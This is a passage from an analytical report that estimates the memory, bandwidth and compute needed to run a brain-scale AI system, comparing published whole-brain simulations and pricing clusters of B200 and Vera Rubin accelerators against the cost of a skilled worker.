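Hardware supply looks much larger when brains are counted by FLOP/s instead of memory. Jacob Cannell estimated that the computing power NVIDIA produced in 2021, about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, was equivalent to 5 million brains. In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Steven Byrnes pointed out that counting by memory capacity would cut this by a factor of about 1,000, to 5,000. Cannell replied that capacity limits how large a model fits on a reasonable number of GPUs, while FLOP/s and bandwidth limit its speed. The two counts still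 differ by a factor of about 1,000. A thousand Vera Rubin racks have enough computing power for about 230,000 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, but enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 200.

### Byrnes's single card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-level system at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run such a system at no less than a fifth of human speed.

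The 2023 PC has an RTX 4090, an NVIDIA graphics card with 24 GB of memory, about 1 TB/s of bandwidth and a speed of 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes's original memory limit of about 10 GB fits easily on the card. He later raised the limit to 100 GB but kept both probabilities, saying his estimates already allowed for such a change.

Under the rule, one RTX 4090 is not enough, because storing 100 GB takes five and performing 10¹⁴ FLOP/s takes two. One card would be enough only if the true requirements are well below Byrnes's limits, as he expects for arithmetic, or if the PC can keep most of the knowledge in its ordinary memory until it is needed. A single B200 or Rubin meets the low requirement for both memory and compute.

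### Cannell's hundred cards

Cannell accepts 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second as a reasonable central estimate but thinks one RTX 4090 falls far short of it. The card's peak speed applies only to dense matrix multiplication, which multiplies one full grid of numbers by another and lets the card use each weight many times per fetch from memory. Simulating a single brain doesn't allow that reuse. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell (2022) estimates that this makes GPUs about 1,000 times less efficient than their peak speeds suggest.

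One response is to turn the brain's work into dense multiplication anyway. Cannell estimates that at most one in ten possible connections within a patch of cortex exists, so a grid with an entry for every possible connection would have 10¹⁵ entries, mostly zeros. Running it 100 times a second takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, a thousand times Byrnes's limit. At one byte per entry, a single copy would need 56 B200s for arithmetic, 5,209 for memory capacity and 12,500 for memory bandwidth.

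Fetching only the weights that spikes reach is better, and it takes 100 TB/s of memory bandwidth, the middle requirement. An RTX 4090 supplies 1 TB/s, so Cannell calculates that 100 cards are needed.

That division is correct, but 100 cards couldn't hold the model, because their combined 2.4 TB of memory allows only about a fifth of a bit per synapse. At one byte per synapse the model needs 4,167 cards, and even at one bit it needs 521. The RTX 4090 takes the same 24 milliseconds as the B200 to read its whole memory, so capacity runs out first on both. Cannell's own post fits this result better than the figure of 100 does. In it, Cannell names memory capacity and bandwidth as the main constraints, ahead of FLOP/s, and expects early human-level AI to need 100 to 1,000 high-end GPUs. With the 80 GB GPUs of that time, this would be 8 to 80 TB of memory.

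Byrnes argues that good software wouldn't have 10¹⁴ weights to fetch each second, though he doesn't dispute what fetching that many would require. Neurons in the cortex form small columns of about 100 cells, and a programmer who knew what a column does might write it as a single unit, without simulating its neurons. Where the brain represents something by a scattered set of active cells, the program could use a serial number. Byrnes also points out that separate AI models already recognise speech, produce speech, analyse images and control robots reasonably well, and he believes each would compress to less than 1 GB.

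This is good evidence that some skills need far less than one byte per synapse. It is weaker evidence about a machine that has all such skills at a human level and keeps learning, because the dispute is about how much memory such a machine needs. Byrnes's list of the most likely ways to be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more includes the possibility that one should count synapses after all, and that the machine would need 10 to 100 TB. He also writes that understanding why a learner might need spare capacity turned his vague worry about Cannell's argument into a specific one, that bandwidth might be a serious constraint.

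The two estimates are therefore for different kinds of software. A program that stores something for every synapse needs hundreds of B200s or thousands of gaming cards, well above Cannell's 100. One that doesn't represent individual synapses might need a single accelerator. The rule gives the hardware each would need, but nobody has written either program at human level, so it is unknown which is possible.

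### Running many copies at once

A machine with 521 B200s has 4,168 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and one brain-sized model uses 100 TB/s. That is enough bandwidth for about 42 copies of the model if they use the same stored weights but fetch them separately. The equivalent machine with 348 Rubins could serve about 67 copies.

In principle, the owner could use the spare bandwidth to run one copy faster instead, up to 42 times human speed. Cannell doubts that large speed-ups are likely on GPUs. In a design that reads every weight 100 times a second, the 521 accelerators couldn't keep up with real time, because they can read all the weights only 42 times a second. The speed-up requires software that fetches only the weights it needs.

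Batching reads a weight once and uses it for many inputs. It works well for language models because every user's next step needs the same weights.

It is harder in a brain model, because only a few of the synapses are active at any moment. One solution is for each accelerator to read through all its weights in order, repeatedly, taking 24 milliseconds per pass. It holds each copy's spikes until it reaches the weights they need. With a single copy this is wasteful, because the copy uses only about 2.4% of the weights on each pass. With 42 copies, the accelerator uses each weight about once per pass on average, so it does as much reading as if it fetched the weights separately for each copy. Adding copies beyond 42 doesn't increase the amount of reading.

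Each copy still needs its own memory. The neurons' voltages alone take 100 GB per copy, and the weights almost fill the 521 accelerators, so even the first copy needs one more accelerator. An additional B200 could hold the voltages of almost two copies, but reading and writing them on every pass takes about 8 TB/s per copy, which is nearly all of a B200's bandwidth. Each extra copy therefore requires roughly one extra B200.

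On these assumptions, 1,000 B200s could run about 460 copies, which works out to 2.2 accelerators per copy instead of 521. Cannell's 2022 post gives 100 to 1,000 copies for a cluster of 1,000 GPUs if the copies share most of their memory. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, because Cannell had older GPUs and a less specific design in mind.

The timing may also be too coarse. A spike could take up to 24 milliseconds to affect the next neuron, whereas the brain often passes signals on within a few milliseconds. Reading all the weights every 10 milliseconds would require 10,000 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which would take 1,250 B200s before adding any memory for the copies.

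Language models also have the problem of private memory. As a model writes, it keeps a record of the conversation so far, called the KV cache, and each user's record needs its own memory. Cannell estimates that this is part of why GPUs use perhaps 3 to 10 times less of their arithmetic speed when writing text than when reading a prompt, where they can process many words at once. The record is tiny for simple factual questions, and Cannell thinks more than 1,000 users could share each read from memory if those were the only requests.

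Other ways of reusing a weight restrict what the software can do. Image networks apply one detector across a whole picture, but Cannell thinks this doesn't help with about half the brain, including the parts that handle planning and language. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can process about 1,000 steps of a text together during training because the whole text is already there, which isn't possible for a system that has to finish one thought before starting the next.

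### When copies can't share

Batching saves so much memory only because every copy has the same weights. If each copy learns from its own experience, their weights begin to differ. Forty-two copies with entirely separate weights would need 42 × 521 accelerators, or 21,882, and each read of weights from memory would be used by only one copy.

Storing only the synapses that differ from the original saves memory when a copy has changed few of them. Each change takes about seven bytes, six to identify the synapse and one for the new weight. A copy that has changed 1% of its synapses therefore needs 7 TB, or 37 B200s, compared with 521 for a full copy. The saving disappears once a copy has changed about a seventh of its synapses. The copies also lose some of the benefit of shared reads, because the machine has to check and apply each copy's changes separately.

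Cannell suggests letting the copies pool what they learn. A hundred copies that share weights would learn almost 100 times faster than one and would need to store each lesson only once. But they would also become very alike, and Cannell warns that taking this too far produces an undesirable "hivemind". That would probably be a problem for someone who wants 100 independent researchers, though it may not be for someone who wants 100 workers with the same skills.

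Byrnes considers continuous learning essential to a human-level system, so each copy of the system may well need its own weights. However, he guesses that less than 1% of synaptic events involve the tentative ideas that a learner keeps in reserve, and that the other events could use a much smaller store of settled beliefs. If so, the copies might share the settled beliefs and separately store only their tentative ideas.

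Irregular activity causes a different problem, because different synapses are active in each copy even when all the copies have the same weights. The estimate of 460 copies depends on the accelerators skipping inactive synapses, but matrix hardware is fastest when it multiplies everything, including zeros. Multiplying and adding for all 10¹⁴ synapses on all 42 passes a second takes about 8.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per copy, so 1,000 B200s at 80% utilisation could run only about 216 copies. Even that depends on storing only the real connections, in a compact list. If the hardware needs the weights stored as full grids, with nine zeros for every real weight, they take up 1,000 TB and don't fit on 1,000 B200s.

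### Traffic between accelerators

The rule leaves out the links between accelerators. The weights can stay where they are, but a spike on one accelerator may have to reach synapses stored on hundreds of others. If 100 billion neurons fire once a second and each spike takes eight bytes to describe, the spikes add up to 0.8 TB/s. In the simplest design, every accelerator receives every spike.

A group of eight-GPU B200 servers couldn't do this. Each GPU can receive only 0.05 TB/s from outside its server, so a whole server can take in 0.4 TB/s, half of what it needs. Each GPU in NVIDIA's 72-GPU Blackwell rack has the same outside connection, so the whole rack can take in 3.6 TB/s. The rack can receive each spike once and pass it round on its internal links, which carry 0.9 TB/s to each GPU, just enough for one copy of each spike. In the Vera Rubin rack, each GPU's internal links are about two-thirds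 faster.

For 42 copies, the same design would send about 34 TB/s to every accelerator, far more than any of these links can carry. The copy counts above are therefore upper limits based on memory and arithmetic alone. To get near them, programmers would have to place neurons that connect to each other on the same accelerator, so that most spikes never leave it. Most of the brain's connections are short, which makes this easier.

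## What full-scale brain simulations have needed in practice

In theory, a model with 10¹⁴ synapses needs 521 B200s for memory and 13 for bandwidth. Two Chinese research groups have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, and both used far more hardware than that. Only one published a speed, and its network ran at least 65 times slower than real time.

### A human-sized network on 14,012 GPUs

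*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, called the Digital Brain or Digital Twin Brain. The simulation ran on 14,012 GPUs, each with 16 GB of high-bandwidth memory and 819 GB/s of bandwidth. Together they had 224 TB of memory, about 11,500 TB/s of bandwidth and a peak speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is about twice the middle requirement for memory, 115 times that for bandwidth and 150 times that for arithmetic.

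The simulation uses a simple neuron model called leaky integrate-and-fire. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and fires if the total crosses a threshold. For each millisecond of brain time, the program updates every neuron, sends out the spikes and waits for the slowest GPU to finish.

Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired an average of 7 times a second, 78.8 seconds when they fired 15 times and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times. This was fast compared with earlier work. In 2012 an IBM supercomputer took 388 seconds to simulate each second of a network with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses.

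GPU memory limited the size of the network. Lu and colleagues gave each neuron in the cortex an average of 1,000 inputs and each neuron in the cerebellum 100, although they note that a real neuron can have up to 10,000. Multiplying neurons by inputs gives about 24 trillion connections, half the published number of synapses. The published figure seems to include each connection twice, because each acts through two types of receptor.

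Even 24 trillion connections are hard to fit into 224 TB, which allows 9.4 bytes for each, because the connection table that Lu and colleagues describe takes 18 bytes per connection. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) says that the Digital Brain doesn't store information about individual synapses. That would explain how the network fitted, but it conflicts with the published table. The run is therefore poor evidence for how much memory a fully stored network needs.

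### Where the bandwidth went

The published figures give the bandwidth that the machine had available for each synaptic event at the lowest firing rate:

Events per simulated second: 47.8 × 10¹² × 7 = 3.3 × 10¹⁴

Bytes the GPUs could move in 65 seconds: 1.15 × 10¹⁶ × 65 = 7.5 × 10¹⁷

Bytes available per event: about 2,200

The paper estimate assumed one byte per event. Counting each connection only once would double the 2,200. The GPUs may have moved less data than that, since their memory may have been idle much of the time.

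Part of the gap comes from scattered memory access, which wastes most of each block of data that a GPU fetches. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the same run, attributes this to sparse spikes. While adding up incoming spikes, each GPU reached only 2 to 5 billion FLOP/s, at most 0.05% of its peak.

Going from 7 to 15 spikes a second added 13.8 seconds, enough time to move about 400 bytes per extra event at the available bandwidth. A few wasted memory blocks per event could account for that. But if the trend in the three timings continued down to zero spikes, a simulated second would still take about 50 seconds.

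Most of those 50 seconds seem to come from coordinating so many GPUs. Lu and colleagues also timed a single GPU, which had no others to wait for, running 10 million neurons with about 100 inputs each. It took 17.8 seconds per simulated second at about 4 spikes a second, and 24.3 seconds at 12. Scaling these times to an average GPU's share of the full network gives roughly 20 seconds at 7 spikes a second, well below 65. The comparison is rough because the full network didn't divide evenly among the GPUs.

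A spike has to pass through both servers' ordinary processors and the network between them to reach a GPU in another server, so the pattern of connections matters as well as their number. Lu and colleagues tested this with an artificial brain in which each small region connected to only two neighbours. It ran much faster than the realistic one, though both had the same number of neurons, inputs per neuron and GPUs. In the realistic network, placing neurons that communicate heavily on the same GPU cut traffic at the busiest point by up to about half. Golosio and colleagues also call communication between servers the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons, whether the servers use GPUs or ordinary processors.

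If B200s also needed 2,200 bytes of available bandwidth per event, the middle requirement of 10¹⁴ events a second would take about 28,000 of them. Bandwidth would then replace memory capacity as the largest of the three needs. This forecast is too pessimistic, because much of the waste in the Shanghai machine came from slow links and waiting. Each of its servers had a 25 GB/s network connection, whereas a modern NVIDIA rack carries 900 GB/s or more to each GPU.

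### CerebroSim and 100 trillion synapses

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) reported a network with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the same number as in the middle requirement. The network ran on 18,432 nodes, or servers, of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen, which has no GPUs. Each node has 608 general-purpose cores, 64 GB of high-bandwidth memory and 512 GB of slower memory.

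The program sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of the machine's peak. Feng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to irregular memory access and the small amount of arithmetic done on each item fetched. They report computing times of around 2,900 seconds but not how much brain time the program simulated, so its speed can't be compared with the Digital Brain's.

CerebroSim's communication results suggest that programmers can avoid some of the Digital Brain's overhead. The average message between processes was only 357 bytes, while the network approaches full speed with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so CerebroSim bundles messages that are going the same way. Because signals take time to travel through the brain, an average spike isn't due for about 76 steps, and the program can send it while the processors are calculating. The whole program ran 59% to 262% faster with these changes than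 with standard communication methods. Quadrupling the number of nodes from 4,608 to 18,432 made it almost 3.8 times as fast.

The whole-brain network needs at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. Those nodes have about 2,650 TB of memory, or 27 bytes per synapse, and only a ninth of it is high-bandwidth. The weights take up a small part of the total memory. When a spike arrives, a process has to look up which of its neurons should receive it. A simple index has an entry for every neuron in the brain, which at four bytes per entry would take 344 GB, but each process has only 36 GB. CerebroSim keeps entries only for neurons that connect to that process, which cut memory use by 35% in a test on 144 nodes.

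The program can save more memory by recreating each synapse when a spike has to pass through it, instead of storing it. This works because a random-number generator chooses each synapse's target, weight and delay, and it produces the same values whenever it starts from the same seed. In the same test, which covered 0.78% of the brain's regions, this method reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original. Feng and colleagues give no equivalent figure for the whole brain.

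Golosio and colleagues do store every synapse. They ran a smaller random network on up to 1,024 GPUs with 64 GB each, using the NEST GPU simulator. The table compares each machine's available memory, which is an upper limit on what the program used.

| | Lu and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Golosio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 86 billion | 230 million |
| Synapses | 47.8 trillion | 100 trillion | 2.6 trillion |
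| Hardware | 14,012 GPUs | 4,608 nodes (minimum) | 1,024 GPUs |
| Memory | 224 TB | 2,650 TB | 66 TB |
| Memory per synapse | 4.7 bytes | 27 bytes | 25 bytes |

One byte per synapse is therefore optimistic for a program that simulates individual neurons. At 25 bytes, 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 13,000 B200s instead of 521. Using slower memory as well could considerably reduce the number of GPUs, as it does on LineShine. 36 Vera Rubin racks, with 2,592 GPUs, would have as much memory as the 4,608 nodes if both kinds are counted.

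### Human-scale estimates and the memory wall

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates hardware needs for two kinds of simulation. One uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The other divides each neuron into five compartments, models the electrical currents in each, and lets synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use. Neither includes the long-term changes needed to form new memories.

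They conclude that simulating a human brain would take a large cluster, but one no larger than the biggest AI clusters. Their example is xAI's Colossus, which then had 100,000 H100s and a theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The more detailed simulation would also need roughly 8,000 TB of memory, about what a cluster of that size has at 80 GB per GPU.

Like the 2008 emulation estimates, these figures are high partly because the simulations update everything at fixed intervals, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only when spikes arrive would cut the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude. The saving is smaller for detailed neuron models, whose currents change continuously, and for networks with so many spikes that tracking them takes substantial computation.

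The estimates also assume that the links between chips can keep up with the processors. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt this. They consider memory capacity and these links the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains. Peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for link bandwidth. Over ten years, those rates multiply arithmetic speed by about 240, memory bandwidth by about 10 and link bandwidth by about 5. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall.

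Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. The El Capitan supercomputer has about 42,400 times the arithmetic speed of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, but only 540 times the memory. A forecast based on the falling price of FLOP/s would therefore predict affordable brain simulations too early. The latest accelerators are partly an exception, because memory bandwidth rose 2.4-fold from the B200 to Rubin while 16-bit arithmetic speed rose 1.8-fold. Memory capacity, however, rose by only 50–60%.

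### What the simulated networks can't do

Lu and colleagues based their network on scans of one author's brain. The scans show roughly how many neurons each small region has and how strongly regions connect, but not which neuron connects to which. The program set the individual connections and their weights at random, within those limits.

At rest, the network's simulated scan signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real ones. The high correlation is unsurprising, because Lu and colleagues had adjusted the model to follow those same signals. They made the adjustments on a version with 200 million neurons and used the results to set up the full-sized one.

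Lu and colleagues also tested the network on a task in which the scanned author rated how pleasant pictures were. They gave the network an input calculated to reproduce the author's recorded activity in the main visual area, rather than the pictures themselves. Activity across the simulated brain then had an average correlation of 0.53 with the scans. A separate statistical model used this activity to predict the author's 30 ratings, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ones. The result suggests that the large-scale wiring carries some useful information, but it doesn't show that the network can recognise a picture or choose a rating.

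Feng and colleagues show firing patterns for 5,638 of their neurons, in a normal and an epileptic version of the network, but they don't show it performing a task. They kept the synaptic weights fixed because they think biologists don't yet know enough to model learning across a whole brain. Fixed random weights also let the simulation regenerate synapses from a seed instead of storing them. Learning would change the weights in ways the seed can't reproduce, so a machine that learns would have to store at least those changes.

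In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the Digital Brain, Wang and Aimone (2024) estimate that the model has about a tenth of the brain's synapses and ran on a machine about a tenth as fast as an exascale computer (10¹⁸ FLOP/s). They infer that today's largest supercomputers are roughly big enough to model every synapse, if the neurons are as simple as the Digital Brain's and the simulation doesn't have to run in real time. They expect learning and realistic dendrites to greatly increase the computation needed, perhaps until neurons take more computation to simulate than synapses.

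Software that doesn't imitate individual neurons could be much cheaper to run, because it could use the large, regular multiplications that accelerators are built for. The low utilisation in these runs is a good reason to expect the same in other synapse-by-synapse brain simulations, but it is much weaker evidence about the hardware that a neural network designed for accelerators would need to match the brain's abilities.

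## Pricing the machine and an hour of its use

A machine that holds one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses needs 521 B200s. In late 2026 its servers would cost about $40 million, and renting the same number of accelerators would cost $2,600 to $7,500 an hour. The hourly range is wide mainly because providers' rates for the same chip vary with how long the customer commits and whether the provider can take the hardware back.

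### Prices in late 2026

There are no official list prices, so purchase prices have to come from buyers, researchers and analysts. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from second-hand accelerators and compare its price with that of a new eight-B200 system. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) uses purchase orders for racks of the GB300, a later Blackwell accelerator with 288 GB of memory. For the Vera Rubin rack, the best available figure is an estimate the bank Morgan Stanley made before shipments began, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*.

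CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI hardware, publishes its hourly rental rates, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a market-wide estimate.

| What the money buys | Price | Per accelerator | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One B200 | $45,000–55,000 | $45,000–55,000 | 2026 | Thunder Compute |
| One Rubin, bought as part of a rack | $55,000 | $55,000 | mid-2026 | Tom's Hardware |
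| Server with 8 B200s | $600,000 | $75,000 | March 2026 | Cao and colleagues |
| GB300 rack, 72 accelerators | just under $5.0 million | $69,000 | August 2026 | Data Gravity |
| Vera Rubin rack, 72 accelerators | $7.8 million | $108,000 | mid-2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| One B200 for an hour, on demand | $14.38 | $14.38 | December 2026 | CoreWeave |
| One B200 for an hour, spot | $5.01 | $5.01 | December 2026 | CoreWeave |
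| One B200 for an hour, market estimate | $9.52 | $9.52 | 28 November 2026 | EconoTimes |

Spot capacity is cheap because the provider can reclaim it at short notice, so it suits a job that can stop and restart but not a system that has to respond all day.

The purchase prices are uncertain. For a GB300 rack, Morgan Stanley's figure is about $4 million, Data Gravity's purchase orders come to just under $5.0 million, and press reports have given $6–6.5 million. A volume discount probably explains part of the gap, since Morgan Stanley's figure is for the largest cloud companies and the purchase orders were small. For the Vera Rubin rack, a source gave Tom's Hardware a price of about $7 million in late March, while Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* cites an estimate of $9.1 million by the research firm Bernstein. Most racks that NVIDIA ships in 2026 are still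 GB300s, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates; NVL72 Output Value to Exceed US$710 Billion* (2026), which forecasts that Vera Rubin will take the largest share in 2027.

Estimates of the market rent also differ. In early December, *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) reported hourly prices for a B200 of $8.92 from the index company Ornn and $6.62 from SemiAnalysis. According to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, SemiAnalysis averages many providers' prices and gives the largest clouds more weight. Only its H100 index also includes a survey of contract prices, so its B200 figure depends on the rates providers post.

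Customers often pay less than those rates. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of actual H100 rentals, which stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, with 36 advertised rates, whose median was $3.53. CoreWeave's on-demand rate for an H100 is $8.07 an hour.

### What the chip's price leaves out

Accelerators make up about half the price of a Vera Rubin rack. The 72 Rubins cost $3.96 million at $55,000 each, and the 36 ordinary processors add $180,000 at $5,000 each. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* gives $2,001,600 for memory, and Tom's Hardware attributes much of that to the processors' own memory and to flash storage. That leaves about $1.7 million for switches, network cards, circuit boards, cooling and power supplies, or somewhat more if the memory figure includes HBM already counted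 in the Rubins' price.

Data Gravity estimates that installing and connecting a GB300 rack in a data centre that is ready for it raises the cost from about $5.0 million to $5.7 million. The higher figure still excludes shared storage and the central switches that join many racks into a cluster.

A new building costs even more. Wccftech reports that Morgan Stanley assumes infrastructure for a 100-megawatt AI data centre costs $660 million, or $6.6 million per megawatt, spread over ten years. The building outlasts the chips, so only part of its cost should count towards one set of accelerators.

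Electricity is a smaller expense than many people expect. An estimate starts with the power the servers draw, multiplied by the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the ratio of the whole site's electricity use to that of its computers. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and power losses add 20%. Using the servers' rated power gives a high estimate. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025), Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues combined measurements from a server with eight H100s with published benchmark data, and found that even demanding training jobs drew on average no more than 76% of the manufacturer's 10.2-kilowatt rating for the server.

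Someone also has to replace failed parts and keep the software running. A company that runs one small cluster may need nearly as many people for this as a large site with thousands of servers.

### Owning 521 accelerators

A buyer who needs 521 accelerators has to buy 66 servers, which leaves seven accelerators spare. At $600,000 each, the servers cost $39.6 million. Data Gravity's installation costs are about 14% of the rack's price, and the same share here adds $5.4 million.

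At 14.3 kilowatts per server, the machine draws up to 944 kilowatts. With a PUE of 1.2, the site needs 1,133 kilowatts. Building that much data-center capacity costs about $7.5 million. Electricity costs $113 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, slightly above the US industrial average of 9.2 cents in June 2026. If the servers drew 76% of their rated power, as the H100 server did, electricity would cost $86 an hour.

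The table spreads these costs over every hour of four or five years and counts the hardware as worth nothing after that. It also includes $100 an hour for one person on duty around the clock.

| | Purchase cost | Per hour, four years | Per hour, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 servers | $39.6 million | $1,130 | $904 |
| Installation and connections | $5.4 million | $154 | $123 |
| Building, spread over ten years | $7.5 million | $85 | $85 |
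| Electricity | | $113 | $113 |
| Staff | | $100 | $100 |
| Total | $52.5 million | $1,582 | $1,325 |

The servers and electricity alone cost $1,243 an hour over four years and $1,017 over five. The full cost is about $3.00 per accelerator-hour over four years and $2.51 over five. Data Gravity estimates a similar $2.56 to $2.88 for a GB300 over five years, with the rack in use 80–90% of the time. Its figure includes rent for data-centre space but has no separate line for electricity, which operators often bill on top of rent.

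The purchase total also fits a much broader estimate. Jensen Huang said on 21 October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, *Adding It Up*, 2026). At that rate, 1,133 kilowatts would cost $57 million.

Interest would add roughly $240 an hour if the buyer borrowed the whole $52.5 million at 8% a year and repaid it steadily, because the average balance would be about half that amount.

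Reselling the hardware would recover little of its purchase price. Cao and colleagues fitted curves to the second-hand prices of two older NVIDIA accelerators. The V100's price fell from $10,000 in 2018 to $60 in March 2026, and the A100's from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900. Both held their value fairly well for the first few years and then lost it quickly. A B200 bought now and sold in four years would be about six years past its release. At that age, the two curves give 7% and 13% of the launch price. Two products are too few for a reliable forecast, but they suggest that assuming no resale value is only slightly too pessimistic.

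### Renting by the hour

Renting 521 accelerators for an hour at $5 each costs $2,605. If 42 copies of the model share the machine, that is $62 per copy. Each copy also needs one extra accelerator, which raises this to about $67.

A rate of $5 an hour was realistic in January 2026, when the market price of a B200 was slightly less, according to Digital Citizen. By December, CoreWeave offered that rate only for spot capacity. The next table therefore adds the late-November market estimate and CoreWeave's on-demand rate, with the four-year cost of ownership for comparison.

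| Cost per hour | Rented at $5 | Rented at $9.52 | Rented at $14.38 | Owned, about $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accelerator | $5 | $10 | $14 | $3 |
| 13 accelerators | $65 | $124 | $187 | $39 |
| 521 accelerators, one copy | $2,605 | $4,960 | $7,492 | $1,582 |
| 521 accelerators, each of 42 copies | $62 | $118 | $178 | $38 |
| 1,000 accelerators, each of 460 copies | $11 | $21 | $31 | $7 |

One accelerator is enough for the low requirement. The 13-accelerator machine meets the middle requirement's 100 TB/s of bandwidth but has only 2.5 TB of memory. It would be enough for software that moves as much data as the brain is thought to but stores far less than a byte per synapse. One copy of that software would use all the bandwidth, so sharing the machine among several copies wouldn't make each one cheaper.

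Small machines also have to be bought as whole servers of eight accelerators. An owner who needs one accelerator pays $600,000 for eight, and one who needs 13 pays $1.2 million for 16. The hourly costs in the table apply only if someone else uses the spare accelerators.

The 460 copies are an upper limit, and they all have to use the same weights. A copy with entirely separate weights would cost as much as the first.

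Customers who commit for years pay far less than on-demand rates. Cape Fear Advisors calculates from company filings that five-year contracts bring in $9.7–18.7 million a year per megawatt, while CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million. The 66 servers draw roughly a megawatt, so these rates equal about $2.10 to $4.00 per accelerator-hour on the five-year contracts and $8.65 on the short ones. The five-year rates are close to the cost of ownership and the short-term rate is close to market rents, though the contracts cover different kinds of hardware.

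### Buying memory instead of speed

Other hardware can meet the middle requirement for less money than the B200. Memory capacity determines how many accelerators are needed, so the best choice is the hardware that has the lowest price per gigabyte of memory and still meets the other two needs.

Five GB300 racks cost about $25 million and can hold 100 TB with little room to spare, since CoreWeave lists 279 GB of memory per accelerator, or 100.4 TB across 360 accelerators. Five Vera Rubin racks hold about the same amount and cost $39 million, so the GB300 racks are the better purchase for a single copy. But the Vera Rubin racks cost less per copy when each machine serves as many copies as its bandwidth allows. They can serve about 67 copies at $580,000 each, compared with about 28 at $890,000 each for the GB300 racks.

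Older chips also cost less at CoreWeave's on-demand prices. The table includes only the cost of renting enough whole servers to hold 100 TB. The B200 needs 70 servers here because CoreWeave's B200 servers have 180 GB per accelerator.

| Accelerator | Memory each | Servers for 100 TB | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80 GB | 157 | $5,325 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 89 | $5,796 |
| B300 | 270 GB | 47 | $7,069 |
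| B200 | 180 GB | 70 | $8,053 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 157 | $10,136 |

Although the A100 came out in 2020, 1,256 of them would need only 0.08 TB/s each to reach a combined bandwidth of 100 TB/s. The 0.08 TB/s is a tenth of the bandwidth of each 16 GB GPU in the Digital Brain run.

Two Vera Rubin racks, which might be enough if slower memory holds part of the model, would cost $15.6 million.

Second-hand hardware is cheaper still. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 used V100s. They say it would have cost $22,000 to replicate in March 2026, including servers and network cards. Each V100 has 16 GB of memory, so 49 such clusters would hold 100 TB and cost about $1.1 million, less than two B200 servers.

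The network would limit how fast a simulation could run on the V100s. Each server of eight V100s can receive about 50 GB/s, but the simplest brain model sends 0.8 TB/s of spikes to every server. The machine would run at about a sixteenth of real time unless programmers kept most spikes inside each server. At up to 300 watts each, the V100s alone could draw 1.9 megawatts, twice as much as the 66 B200 servers. Cao and colleagues found that old GPUs use much more energy per word of text and pay off only where electricity is cheap. They also kept 10% more GPUs than they needed, to cover failures.

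### Compared with a skilled worker

Suppose that a skilled worker costs an employer $100 an hour, including benefits and office space, or $200,000 for a 2,000-hour year, and that the software exists and works at human speed. One accelerator rents for $5 to $14 an hour, so the hardware is cheaper than the worker if one is enough. If 13 are needed, they rent for $65 to $187 an hour and are cheaper than the worker only at the lower rents.

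With one copy running on 521 accelerators, the hardware costs 26 to 75 times as much as the worker, so the owner needs many copies to bring the cost of each down to the worker's $100 an hour. If each copy needs one extra accelerator, that takes 28 copies when an accelerator rents for $5 an hour, 55 at $9.52 and 88 at $14.38. An employer with only one job to fill would therefore hire a person, while one with a hundred similar jobs might prefer the machine.

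Cost estimates based on full-scale brain simulations are much higher. Storing 25 bytes per synapse, about what two of the simulations in the previous section had available, would take roughly 13,000 B200s. The servers would cost almost $1 billion, and renting the accelerators at $5 an hour each would cost $65,000 an hour. If 460 copies shared the machine, each would cost about $140 an hour before adding any memory of its own, which is still more than the worker.

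These comparisons depend much more on the memory estimate than on the price of an accelerator. The rental prices in the table differ by a factor of three, while the number of accelerators needed ranges from one to 13,000.

### Common pricing errors

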